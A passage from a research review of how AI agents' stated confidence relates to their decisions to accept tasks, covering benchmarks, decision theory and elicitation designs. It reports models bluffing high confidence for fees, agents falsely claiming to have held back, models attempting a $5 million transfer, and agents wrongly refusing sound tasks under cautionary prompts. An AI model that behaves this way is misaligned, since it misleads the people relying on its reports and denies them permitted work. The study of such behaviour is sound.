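An agent may also have to decide whether to continue a task it has accepted. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a new estimate after every action. They told the models in the prompt that the accuracy of their estimates mattered more than the repairs.

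All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at discriminating between repairs they would complete and repairs they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would complete. Their discrimination then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the ones they would fail. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others. Only four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after their first action.

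Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction when they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each repair. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. These declines were hardly informative about whether a repair would succeed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on repairs that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates separated successes from failures better by the halfway point, when its AUROC had risen from 0.49 to 0.64, but its average estimate was still 58 points too high.

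Different instructions may explain the contradiction. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the repair, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent inspect an unfinished attempt for signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether the instructions were the cause. Either way, the confidence an agent states at the outset may be a poor guide to the probability it acts on later.

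### What a stated probability leaves out

An agent can act on the confidence it states even if that number is wildly inaccurate. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent roughly maximises expected utility, with some randomness, but assume nothing about what it values. They show that if such an agent acts on its stated confidence, its decisions must meet two conditions.

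The first condition is that the stated probability reflects all the information the agent used to judge how likely the event is. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnoses it in forty of them. If the disease turns out to be more common among those forty than among the other sixty, the model's decisions drew on information that was missing from its stated probability. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are more valuable if the event happens.

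Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. Each model stated the probability of an illness in one conversation. In another, it received the same evidence and could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the first condition, counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models. The failures were mostly small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were borderline, and one, Llama on children with fever, violated it.

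A model could fail the first condition just by rounding, without having a hidden belief. If it estimates one patient's risk at 27% and another's at 33%, it might state 30% for both and still treat them differently. Random variation in the stated figure would have the same effect.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for such noise by treating each answer as an imperfect sign of a single underlying degree of belief. Nine models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each of 500 cases per subject, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely the event was and thirteen calling for a decision. If the model acts on one belief, an observer should be able to estimate that belief from some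 of the answers and predict the rest.

Smolin and Wilder's predictions correctly ordered the most capable models' answers in about 80% to 95% of comparisons between two cases. For these models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models' decisions were harder to predict, and their stated probabilities were less informative.

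Smolin and Wilder also tested one reason why the probability a model states in one conversation may not match the decision it makes in another. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A model may therefore form a somewhat different belief each time it considers a case, and act consistently with that belief.

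An agent that always discounts its stated confidence is a more serious problem for the contract analyst. Suppose it divides its stated odds by four on every task, so that when it states 80% it acts as though its chance were 50%. Its stated confidence still contains all the information it uses, and it still accepts more often when that confidence is higher, so it would satisfy both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. To detect this discounting, the analyst needs decisions for which he already knows the right threshold.

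### Decisions with known stakes

Smolin and Wilder included decisions of this kind. In one version, they told the model to act if the probability of the event was at least a third. An agent that divided its stated odds by four would act only when its stated probability reached two-thirds. In another version, they told the model that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, they offered it a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. A risk-neutral agent should use a threshold of one-third in all three versions. Further sets of prompts implied thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

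GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two strongest models, came close to the right threshold in every version. This is good evidence that it acted on roughly the probabilities it stated, at least about patients, games and experiments. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Both models' thresholds depended on how the prompt described the stakes. Models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

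Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet, and they don't take a position on whether such differences are irrational. One way to check this explanation is to compare the bet with the version that has unequal error costs. Risk aversion should raise the threshold for the bet and lower the threshold for the error costs, whereas a dislike of betting should affect only the bet. For example, an agent with a constant coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.5 per point needs a probability of about 51% to accept the bet, because the two points it might win are worth slightly less to it than the one it might lose. With unequal error costs, its threshold is about 27%, because losing two points is more than twice as bad for it as losing one. If the prompt tells it to act at one-third, its attitude to risk makes no difference.

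In Wang and colleagues' exam experiment, described earlier, models that could skip questions rarely did so, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Wang and colleagues measured how often the models' decisions broke the risk-neutral rule and, for each decision that did, how far the stated confidence was from the correct threshold. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, Qwen3-Next-Think nearly followed its stated confidence. It broke the rule about half the time, but its confidence was only 5 points from the threshold on average when it did. GPT-5-nano all but ignored its stated confidence, breaking the rule about four times in five and missing the threshold by 46 points on average.

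Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to each model's stated confidence to determine which questions it would answer. On those same questions, every model's score rose, by between 0.31 and 0.69 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But every score was still below zero, the score for skipping every question. The improvement therefore came from answering less, and doesn't show that stated confidence was a good guide to which questions to answer. On GPQA Diamond, an easier set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were at most 0.16 when averaged over all penalties, but nine of the ten models scored above zero.

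### The costs a model describes

When nobody states how bad each outcome of a decision would be, an analyst can try to infer how a model weighs the outcomes from what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same models and kinds of diagnosis as in their tests of stated beliefs. They used each model's stated probabilities and its separate decisions to estimate how it weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral against each other. They also asked each model what weights it would use.

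The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched what a perfectly consistent agent would have done with the given weights. For the last column, Yamin and colleagues added the model's previously stated probability to the decision prompt and re-estimated the weights.

| Model | Weights the model described | Weights inferred from its decisions | Inferred weights, with its probability in the prompt |
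| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

All the models described their own priorities inaccurately, often greatly exaggerating how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient didn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate. However, the comparison favored the inferred weights, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. In some of the diagnostic tasks, the models also deferred almost every time. Assuming that they saw almost no downside to deferring would match those decisions whatever probabilities they had stated.

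The last column is directly relevant to the contract experiment. Seeing the probability made the models' decisions more consistent with it, but it also changed the weights Yamin and colleagues inferred. The models deferred less, as though deferral now carried a larger penalty. Asking for a probability just before a decision may therefore change the attitude the experimenter is trying to measure.

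Giving the models the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict the resulting improvement by replacing the old probabilities and keeping the old weights, which should have worked if the information had only corrected the models' beliefs. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement. Predictions that also used new weights, estimated after the change, had a correlation of 0.75.

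Telling a model which weights to use worked better. The inferred weights usually moved towards the requested ones, though some stopped short, some overshot and others moved the wrong way. A principal who writes her tolerance for error into the prompt can't assume the agent will adopt it.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether random errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted their estimates. Errors of about 10% changed the typical ratio between the weights by no more than 2.5%, and averaging five statements of each probability changed it by less than 2%. Neither check covers a model that always errs in the same direction. Suppose a model must either diagnose or rule out an illness, and always states four times the odds it acts on. An analyst who took the stated odds at face value would underestimate by a factor of four how much worse the model considers a missed illness than a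 false alarm.

### Shifted beliefs and misapplied stakes

When a model's decision doesn't suit the stakes, either the stakes changed its probability estimate or it kept the estimate and failed to act on it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measure these failures separately. They first ask a model for a probability five times without mentioning any decision, and average the answers. In a new conversation, they give it the same evidence and the stakes, and ask for a probability and an action in the same reply.

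For example, suppose a model estimates a student's chance of dropping out at 60%. Offering support that the student doesn't need would be ten times as bad as failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should intervene only if the chance is above 91%. If it now estimates 95% and intervenes, its estimate has shifted by 35 points, but its action is consistent with the new estimate. If it still estimates 60% and intervenes, its estimate is stable, but it has misapplied the stakes. The model intervenes in both cases, so its decisions alone would not distinguish them.

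Even a model with stable beliefs would show some shift on this measure, because a single answer rarely equals the average of five. Yamin and colleagues ask the same questions repeatedly to estimate how much shift this random variation causes, and report how far the observed shift exceeds that amount.

The experiment covered six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and 200 cases from 20 datasets, in fields including medicine, finance and education. Each case came with five pairs of costs, described in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet and a financial trade. Before training, the models failed in two ways: they changed their stated beliefs once costs appeared, and they acted against the beliefs they stated.

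The exam results look more like a failure to apply the stakes correctly, because stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. However, every prompt set out a scoring rule, so Wang and colleagues' comparison would not have revealed an effect of scoring itself if it had shifted confidence equally at every penalty.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the small models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that minimised expected cost. They kept five of the datasets and some of the ways of describing the costs out of training, to test whether the models had learned the procedure or only its usual wording. Training made the models substantially more consistent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and cost descriptions they hadn't seen.

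Such training doesn't make a model's probabilities more accurate, because the examples preserve whatever it believed at the start. An overconfident model would become better at acting on its overconfidence. The training also teaches the model to be risk-neutral, since a risk-neutral agent minimises expected cost. An analyst who later inferred risk neutrality from the model's choices would mostly be rediscovering the rule its developers had taught it.

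### Why the contract decisions fitted

These findings seem hard to reconcile with the results from the coding contracts, where a threshold on stated confidence correctly classified nearly all of each model's decisions. Several differences between the experiments might explain the discrepancy.

| Experiment | What the model judged | Where it stated the probability | Stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
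| Coding contracts | Its own success | Same reply, just before the decision | Always $1 each way |
| Exam questions | Its own answer | Same reply as the answer | Penalties from 0.1 to 100 points |
| Diagnosis | A patient's condition | Separate conversation | Usually unstated |
| Kidney disease, Werewolf and experiments | Outside events | Separate prompt | Four ratios, described in three ways |
| Small models before training | Outside events | Both separately and with the decision | Five pairs of costs, described in eight ways |

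The findings conflict partly because the two studies defined a good fit differently. Barkan and colleagues chose whichever threshold best matched a model's decisions, and even a model that accepts everything fits some threshold. Wang and colleagues judged decisions against the risk-neutral threshold for each penalty, so a model that answers everything scores badly when penalties are high.

The size of the stakes is the explanation with the most direct support. Wang and colleagues changed only the penalty in the prompt, which made agreement with the risk-neutral rule fall sharply on the harder exams. The contracts could not have exposed the same weakness because their stakes never changed.

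Stating the probability and the decision together probably helped too. In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, agreement rose for every model when the prompt included the probability that model had given earlier. Stating both in one reply is clearly not enough, because the models taking the exam did so and still ignored the penalties. The order may matter. The contract prompt asked for a likelihood and then a decision, while the exam prompt asked for the answer first and then the confidence. None of these experiments reversed the order.

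More capable models act more consistently on their stated probabilities, as Smolin and Wilder found across nine models. But capability can't explain why models were more consistent on the contracts than on the exam, because several of the models that took the exam were newer than most of those offered contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5's and GPT 4.1's decisions on the contracts closely fitted a threshold, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini often broke the rule on the exam.

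The remaining difference is whether a model judges its own work or something else. A model that has learned to attempt whatever a user asks might attempt a task despite low confidence in its own answer, but still weigh a patient's symptoms carefully. No experiment in the table puts both kinds of question to the same model with the same stakes. DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both Wang and colleagues' exam and Smolin and Wilder's study, but the results can't be compared directly because the confidence thresholds were so different. At the penalties where it went wrong on the exam, it should have answered only if it was at least 91% confident, while no threshold in Smolin and Wilder's study was above one-third.

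## Reasons to decline a task that have nothing to do with risk

An analyst who knows which probability an agent acts on must still assume the fourth premise, that the agent responds to the stated payoffs. In a delegated task the money usually belongs to the principal, and in most experiments it doesn't exist. A model told that a contract pays $1 may treat the dollar as a score to maximise, as its principal's money, or as background to a request it would carry out anyway.

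The threshold depends on how the model treats the dollar. If it treats the dollar as a score and is instructed to maximise profit, it should act risk-neutral, whatever it would do without that instruction. If it treats the dollar as someone else's money, it may guess at that person's attitude to risk, as Claude Opus 5 may have done in the token gambles. If it treats the dollar as background, multiplying the stakes by ten may have no effect. An analyst can look for these differences by changing only who receives the money or only the numbers.

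The agent in earlier examples accepted a $1 contract only if its chance of success was at least 0.8. A nonlinear utility function would explain that, but so would several causes that are compatible with a linear one.

### Tasks an agent should refuse

Some requests should be refused however likely the agent is to succeed. In one simulated task, a user asks for an analysis of a file whose first line marks it as confidential, embargoed jury material. Any current model could write the analysis, but Claude Opus 4.7 declined because of the label. An analyst who put a success probability of nearly 1 into the log-odds formula would wrongly conclude that the model was extraordinarily risk-averse.

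This task comes from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email, file storage and bank accounts. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the agent should do it. The other differs in a single respect that gives the agent good reason to stop or ask a question, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a necessary tool that is broken. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

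Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) were statistically tied for the highest score, and GPT-4o had the lowest at 33.0%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini did better than Opus on the sound tasks (90.5% to 76.5%) but worse on the flawed ones (65.4% to 79.0%). Counting refusals alone would make Opus look more risk-averse than Gemini, although neither model stood to gain or lose anything.

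If these refusals came from an aversion to risk, they should be more common when a mistake does lasting harm. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that change something, such as deleting files or sending money, with tasks that only ask for a report. The share of answers counted as refusals was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.0% respectively.

The analyst can also use the paired design to detect refusals of this kind, by fixing the flaw, keeping the stakes the same and offering the task again. If the agent now accepts, the flaw was the reason it declined. The test is most reliable for flaws like the confidentiality label, which don't affect the chance of success. If a request for economic data omits the year and the file covers four years, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, so supplying the year also raises the chance of success.

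It isn't always obvious whether an agent has declined a task. In 17.8% of attempts at flawed tasks, the models took no harmful action but never said they were declining. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account and failed only because it held $4,825, which would look like restraint in a record showing only that no money moved.

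### Instructions to be careful

A cautious prompt can raise an agent's threshold for accepting a task, whatever its utility curve, and the wording of the coding-contract prompt may have done this. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding cautionary sentences to three models' system prompts. A mild version allowed the model to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. A strict version listed checks to make before acting and told the model not to proceed if any failed. The table shows how often each model wrongly declined a sound task.

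| Model | No addition | Mild version | Strict version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8% | 29.1% | 40.7% |

The tasks were the same in every column. To find out whether a model had become better at spotting flaws or just quicker to refuse, Liu and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

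d′ = z(share of flawed tasks refused) − z(share of sound tasks refused),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that refuses more of everything can keep the same d′. Opus's d′ was 1.73 without the additions and 1.77 with the strict version, so the instructions lowered its bar for refusing without improving its judgement. The strict version did improve the other two models' judgement, raising d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek. It was written by people who knew which flaws the benchmark contained, so it probably told the models what to look for. That may be why DeepSeek declined fewer sound tasks under the strict version than under the mild one.

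An analyst can test how much of a threshold comes from wording by replacing the cautionary sentence with an explicit rule, such as accepting any $1 contract with at least an even chance of success. If the threshold moves to 0.5, the old wording probably accounted for the difference.

### Budgets that can run out

An agent with a limited budget may turn down a good gamble because losing would end its chance to earn anything more. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, each payoff changes the agent's budget, which could be money, computing time or a user's patience. The agent must stop when the budget reaches zero, and it never owes more than it has. It maximises its total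 payoff, so its utility curve is straight.

Suppose such an agent has $1 left. It can take a $1 contract now, and three more contracts will follow that it is certain to complete for $1 each. If it declines the first, it will earn $3. If it accepts and succeeds, it will earn $4. If it accepts and fails, it loses its last dollar and never reaches the easy contracts. Accepting is worthwhile when

4p − (1 − p) ≥ 3,

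or p ≥ 0.8.

Now suppose the agent has 25 cents left and no contracts after this one. Success still earns it $1, but failure costs it only 25 cents, and someone else covers the other 75. It should accept when p − 0.25 × (1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 0.2. An analyst who ignored the budget would estimate the agent's risk-aversion coefficient as 1.39 in the first case and −1.39 in the second.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. An agent with a small budget tends to play safe when many rounds remain and to gamble when few remain. With a large enough budget, it chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

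They also tried a coin game on five language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a sure $1 and a coin toss that wins or loses $10. If debts are forgiven, the coin is the better first choice in a three-round game, with an expected final budget of $6.88 against $6.50 for the sure dollar. In a ten-round game, taking the sure dollar every time ends with $11. Tossing the coin first gives an even chance of having $11 with nine rounds left, which is worth $20, and an even chance of ending with nothing, for an expected final budget of $10.

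The three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the coin in the short game and the sure dollar in the long one. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they all took the sure dollar in the short game too. The two models without reasoning always took the sure dollar. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a statistical result. The prompt was also ambiguous about whether a bankrupt player still owed money. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a possible loss of only its $1 in the short game but the full $10 in the long one, so its change of choice doesn't show that it understood the effect of the longer game.

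A principal who has to cover the agent's losses can't fix the problem by raising the penalty. With 25 cents left, the agent's threshold is 0.2 whether failure nominally costs $1 or $100. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, paying more for a safe alternative can work, if there is one. An analyst can detect the effect by offering the same contract with different budgets and different numbers of contracts to follow. Neither change should affect the choices of an agent that has constant absolute risk aversion and isn't at risk of being stopped.

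### Agents that earn a fee

Some agents may benefit from being hired even if they do the job badly. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself at some cost or pay an agent a smaller, fixed fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before the user decides, the agent reports high or low confidence. A low report can work as a refusal, because if the user then does the task herself, the agent gives up the fee but she never sees it fail.

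A patient agent may therefore decline difficult work to protect its reputation. In the simplest case, failing would lose the agent all its future fees, and refusing would lose it none. If those future fees are worth five times the present one, it should take the job only if 5 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which again gives a threshold of 0.8. The calculation doesn't include the principal's gain or loss.

Less patient agents have reason to bluff. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without penalty. The opposite distortion, giving a low report on an easy task, can occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks that most agents are dishonest.

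They then gave a language model the agent's role and its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report had to come from the incentives rather than from misjudged ability. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on easy tasks. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it. When the user was certain to act on a high report, the model estimated the chance that she would at 68% on average.

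In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. Its reports were also less informative inside the game, as the difference in average confidence between questions it got right and those it got wrong fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

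Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent if the agent behaved as it did in the first experiment. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported, 71% of that loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell many of the hard tasks from the easy ones. These results come from a model playing an agent that earns fees, so they don't show that deployed agents pursue fees, though training on users' approval could conceivably create a similar incentive. An analyst can check for such an incentive as Arghal and colleagues did, by asking for the model's confidence on the same questions when nothing depends on the answer.

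### Whose attitude to risk?

An agent that acts for someone may also be applying that person's attitude to risk. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of teaching an agent what its principal wants. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Later, the participants made 13 new choices. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 used the earlier choices to predict the new ones, and another used the written instructions. Real bonuses depended on the results.

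The copies that saw people's choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for those that saw written instructions. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the instructions. Much of the gap arose because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%. The gap was also wider for people whose choices departed more often from expected utility, as in Allais's example.

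A copy that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so either kind of information added less than ten percentage points. Some questions were easy because one lottery was plainly better than the other. When the two methods produced agents that differed in accuracy, 56% of participants had picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than guessing.

When agents had both a person's choices and her instructions, and the two implied different predictions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two agents with the same information about the same principal could therefore appear to have different attitudes to risk because they give different weight to her instructions and her choices. To separate an agent's own attitude from its principal's, an analyst could describe a cautious principal and a bold one to the agent and measure how much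 its threshold for accepting tasks changes.

A developer could build an agent as a proxy, which reproduces the user's attitude to risk, or as an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer fixes or keeps within limits. The argument for a proxy is that people may reasonably object to an agent that takes more risk with their affairs than they would, even if it turns out well. But there is also a case for a tool, because a proxy for a reckless user will be reckless too, which may harm other people and leave the developer liable.

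There is also a practical case for tools. People's actual behaviour is better evidence of their attitude to risk than their hypothetical choices are, and their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their preferences among lotteries. Since these descriptions are rather coarse, a developer might do better to assign each user to one of a few ready-made risk classes than to fit an agent to her. This is compatible with Ellis and Huang's finding that an agent learns more from choices than from instructions, because they used lottery choices to predict very similar lottery choices, and a person may want her agent to treat a supply contract quite differently.

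### Does the cause matter?

A behaviourist might reply that a principal doesn't need to care why an agent declines. If the agent reliably turns down $1 contracts when its chance of success is below 0.8, she can plan around that. This is a good answer as long as the agent's disposition and the conditions stay the same.

A principal could predict roughly how often some models will refuse tasks, but not always which tasks they will refuse. When Liu and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times on two models, the overall scores changed by only about three percentage points, but on the flawed tasks, GPT-5.5's result changed between runs in 16% of cases and Kimi K2.5's in 37%. Even the overall rate can depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to different software, which also meant a different hosting service, its success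 rate rose from 79% to 92% on flawed tasks and fell from 76% to 70% on sound ones.

The reply fails when conditions change. The four agents in the table all have a threshold of 0.8 for a $1 contract, but only the first has a curved utility function. In the second column, the contract's gain and loss both double, while any fees and later contracts stay the same.

| Reason for the 0.8 threshold | Stakes double | Principal drops the instruction to be careful | No more work will follow |
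| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Instruction to accept only when at least 80% confident | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $1 budget, with three easy contracts to follow | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fixed fee, with a reputation to protect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Doubling the stakes makes the agent with the small budget less selective, because it could win twice as much but still lose only its last dollar. The agent with a fixed fee would accept the final job even if it was sure to fail.

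Changes in ability can also make an old record misleading. Suppose an agent accepts only tasks with at least a 0.8 probability of success, and it faces five tasks with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It accepts two. If an upgrade halves its chance of failure on each task, it will accept four, and a principal who knew only its acceptance rate might think it had become bolder.

An upgrade can also change how readily a model refuses without improving its judgement. DeepSeek V4 Pro was hardly better than V3.2 at telling flawed tasks from sound ones (d′ of 1.32 against 1.27), but it was more inclined to act. It handled 43% of the flawed tasks correctly, down from 52.5%, so a firm relying on the model to stop at flawed tasks would have lost nearly a fifth of that protection by upgrading.

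## Choice designs that separate belief from risk attitude

An agent that accepts $1 contracts only when it states at least 80% confidence may dislike risk, or it may know that its stated confidence tends to be too high. More offers at $1 can't distinguish these explanations, so an analyst has to raise the stakes, let the agent choose between the task and a lottery with the same prize, or add gambles with stated odds. Each method requires a different assumption about the agent.

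### Varying the stakes

Suppose the agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, a, is constant, and its stated log-odds exceed the log-odds it acts on by the same amount, b, on every task. If a contract gains or loses s dollars, the agent's threshold in stated log-odds is

a × s + b.

Separating the two parts requires thresholds at two stakes, because one stake gives only their sum. Suppose the agent's thresholds are 0.802 at $1 and 0.900 at $3, which are log-odds of 1.4 and 2.2. The extra $2 raised the threshold by 0.8 in log-odds, so a is 0.4 per dollar, and subtracting 0.4 from the 1.4 at $1 gives b = 1.0. This agent divides its stated odds by about 2.7, so it treats a stated 80% as roughly 60%, and it is moderately risk-averse. An analyst who assumed that its stated confidence matched the belief it acts on would have calculated a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.4 from the $1 offers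 and 0.73 from the $3 offers.

The two unknowns can be separated because only one responds to what the experimenter varies, as with the slope and intercept in portfolio choice. The slope is also the same whether the analyst measures thresholds in stated confidence or actual success rates, provided the log-odds of each differ by a constant from the log-odds the agent acts on. The two opposite errors described earlier then affect only the intercept.

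The method fails if the agent trusts itself less at higher stakes. A risk-neutral agent that discounted its log-odds by 1.0, plus 0.4 for every dollar at stake, would match the agent in the example at every stake. An agent that works harder when more money is at stake causes the opposite error. It looks less cautious than it is, because its chance of success rises with the stake and it accepts tasks it would otherwise decline.

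A utility curve that isn't exponential also distorts the intercept, but a third stake can reveal the problem. An agent with logarithmic utility, $10 of wealth and no bias has thresholds of 0.525 at $1, 0.576 at $3 and 0.782 at $9. A line fitted to the log-odds of the first two predicts only 0.717 at $9. An analyst who used only $5 and $9 would get an intercept of −0.39 and wrongly conclude that the agent was understating its chances of success.

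Even if the line is perfectly straight, the intercept could come from the agent's beliefs or its preferences. Disappointment aversion adds ln(1 + β) to the threshold at every stake, so an agent that believes its stated confidence and has a β of about 1.7 also produces an intercept of 1.0. To tell which it is, the analyst needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on the agent's preferences.

### Matching probabilities

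Offer the agent a choice between $1 if it solves the task and $1 with a stated probability q. Either way it gets nothing if it doesn't win. If μ is the probability of success that the agent acts on, the expected utility of betting on the task exceeds that of the lottery by

(μ − q) × [u(w + 1) − u(w)].

The bracket is positive for any agent that prefers more money to less, so the agent should bet on the task exactly when μ is greater than q. The shape of the utility curve affects only the strength of that preference. The analyst raises q until the agent switches to the lottery. The switching point is the matching probability, which *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes as a common way to measure subjective probabilities.

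If both agents state 80% for a task, the agent with b = 1.0 would switch at about 60%. The disappointment-averse agent would switch at 80%, because it gives extra weight to losing in both bets.

The underlying idea goes back to Frank Ramsey. If someone doesn't care whether the better prize depends on an event happening or on its not happening, she must consider the two equally likely. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out that this holds even if she is sensitive to risk. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022), the matching method seems to have originated with Smith in 1961, and Ducharme and Donnell put it into practice in 1973. Grether, Holt and Karni later adapted it.

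*Explaining the BDM* notes that a list of such choices gives honest answers as long as people never choose a dominated gamble. This main assumption is weak because it doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu* (Holt and Smith, 2016) tested the method on a problem whose correct probability follows from Bayes' rule. A menu of lottery choices produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than either a pricing procedure or a scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts.

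The best-documented problem is that people like to bet on themselves. Benoît and colleagues review several experiments that found this. In one, by Owens and colleagues, participants could bet on their own answer to a question or on a stranger's answer to a different one. Given the beliefs they reported, participants would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 65% of the time.

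To measure the effect, Benoît and colleagues elicited people's beliefs about their chances of placing in the top half on a task in two ways. One was the usual matching method, and in the other, participants in effect chose which of two tasks to bet on themselves in, so any preference for betting on their own ability applied equally to both options. The usual method inflated their reported beliefs by 18%. With the new method, people put their chance of being in the top half at 54% on average, whereas an unbiased group would average 50%. Benoît and colleagues conclude that at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence came from motives other than money.

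If an agent values a prize 18% more when it earns it through its own work, and it puts its chance of success at 60%, it will not switch to the lottery until the lottery's probability of paying, q, reaches about 71%. A language model trained to attempt whatever users ask could show a similar bias without any taste for betting. An analyst could adapt the remedy by replacing the plain lottery with a trivial coding task that the agent always completes, followed by a draw that pays with probability q, so that both prizes depend on the agent's own work.

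The agent should also have to attempt the original task whichever bet it chooses. Otherwise, an agent that hates producing broken code may choose the lottery to avoid the work. If such an agent dislikes failure as much as losing $3 and expects to succeed with 80% probability, it would switch to the lottery at q = 0.2.

Some agents may dislike unknown odds. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* warns that matching depends on the agent seeing the lottery's odds as known and treating each bet separately, instead of using one to hedge another. An agent that believes its chance of success is 80% but dislikes the uncertainty might switch at 60%, just as an agent that believes 60% would. Bets on failure can help distinguish them. The agent that believes 60% should value a bet on failure at 40%, while the one that dislikes unknown odds should value it at less than 20%.

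A bet that pays if the agent fails gives it a reason to fail, so the analyst should offer such bets only after the agent has submitted its code. Benoît and colleagues similarly didn't warn participants that they might later bet on having done badly. They found that people actively disliked such bets, so a low value for a bet on failure isn't conclusive evidence that the agent expects to succeed.

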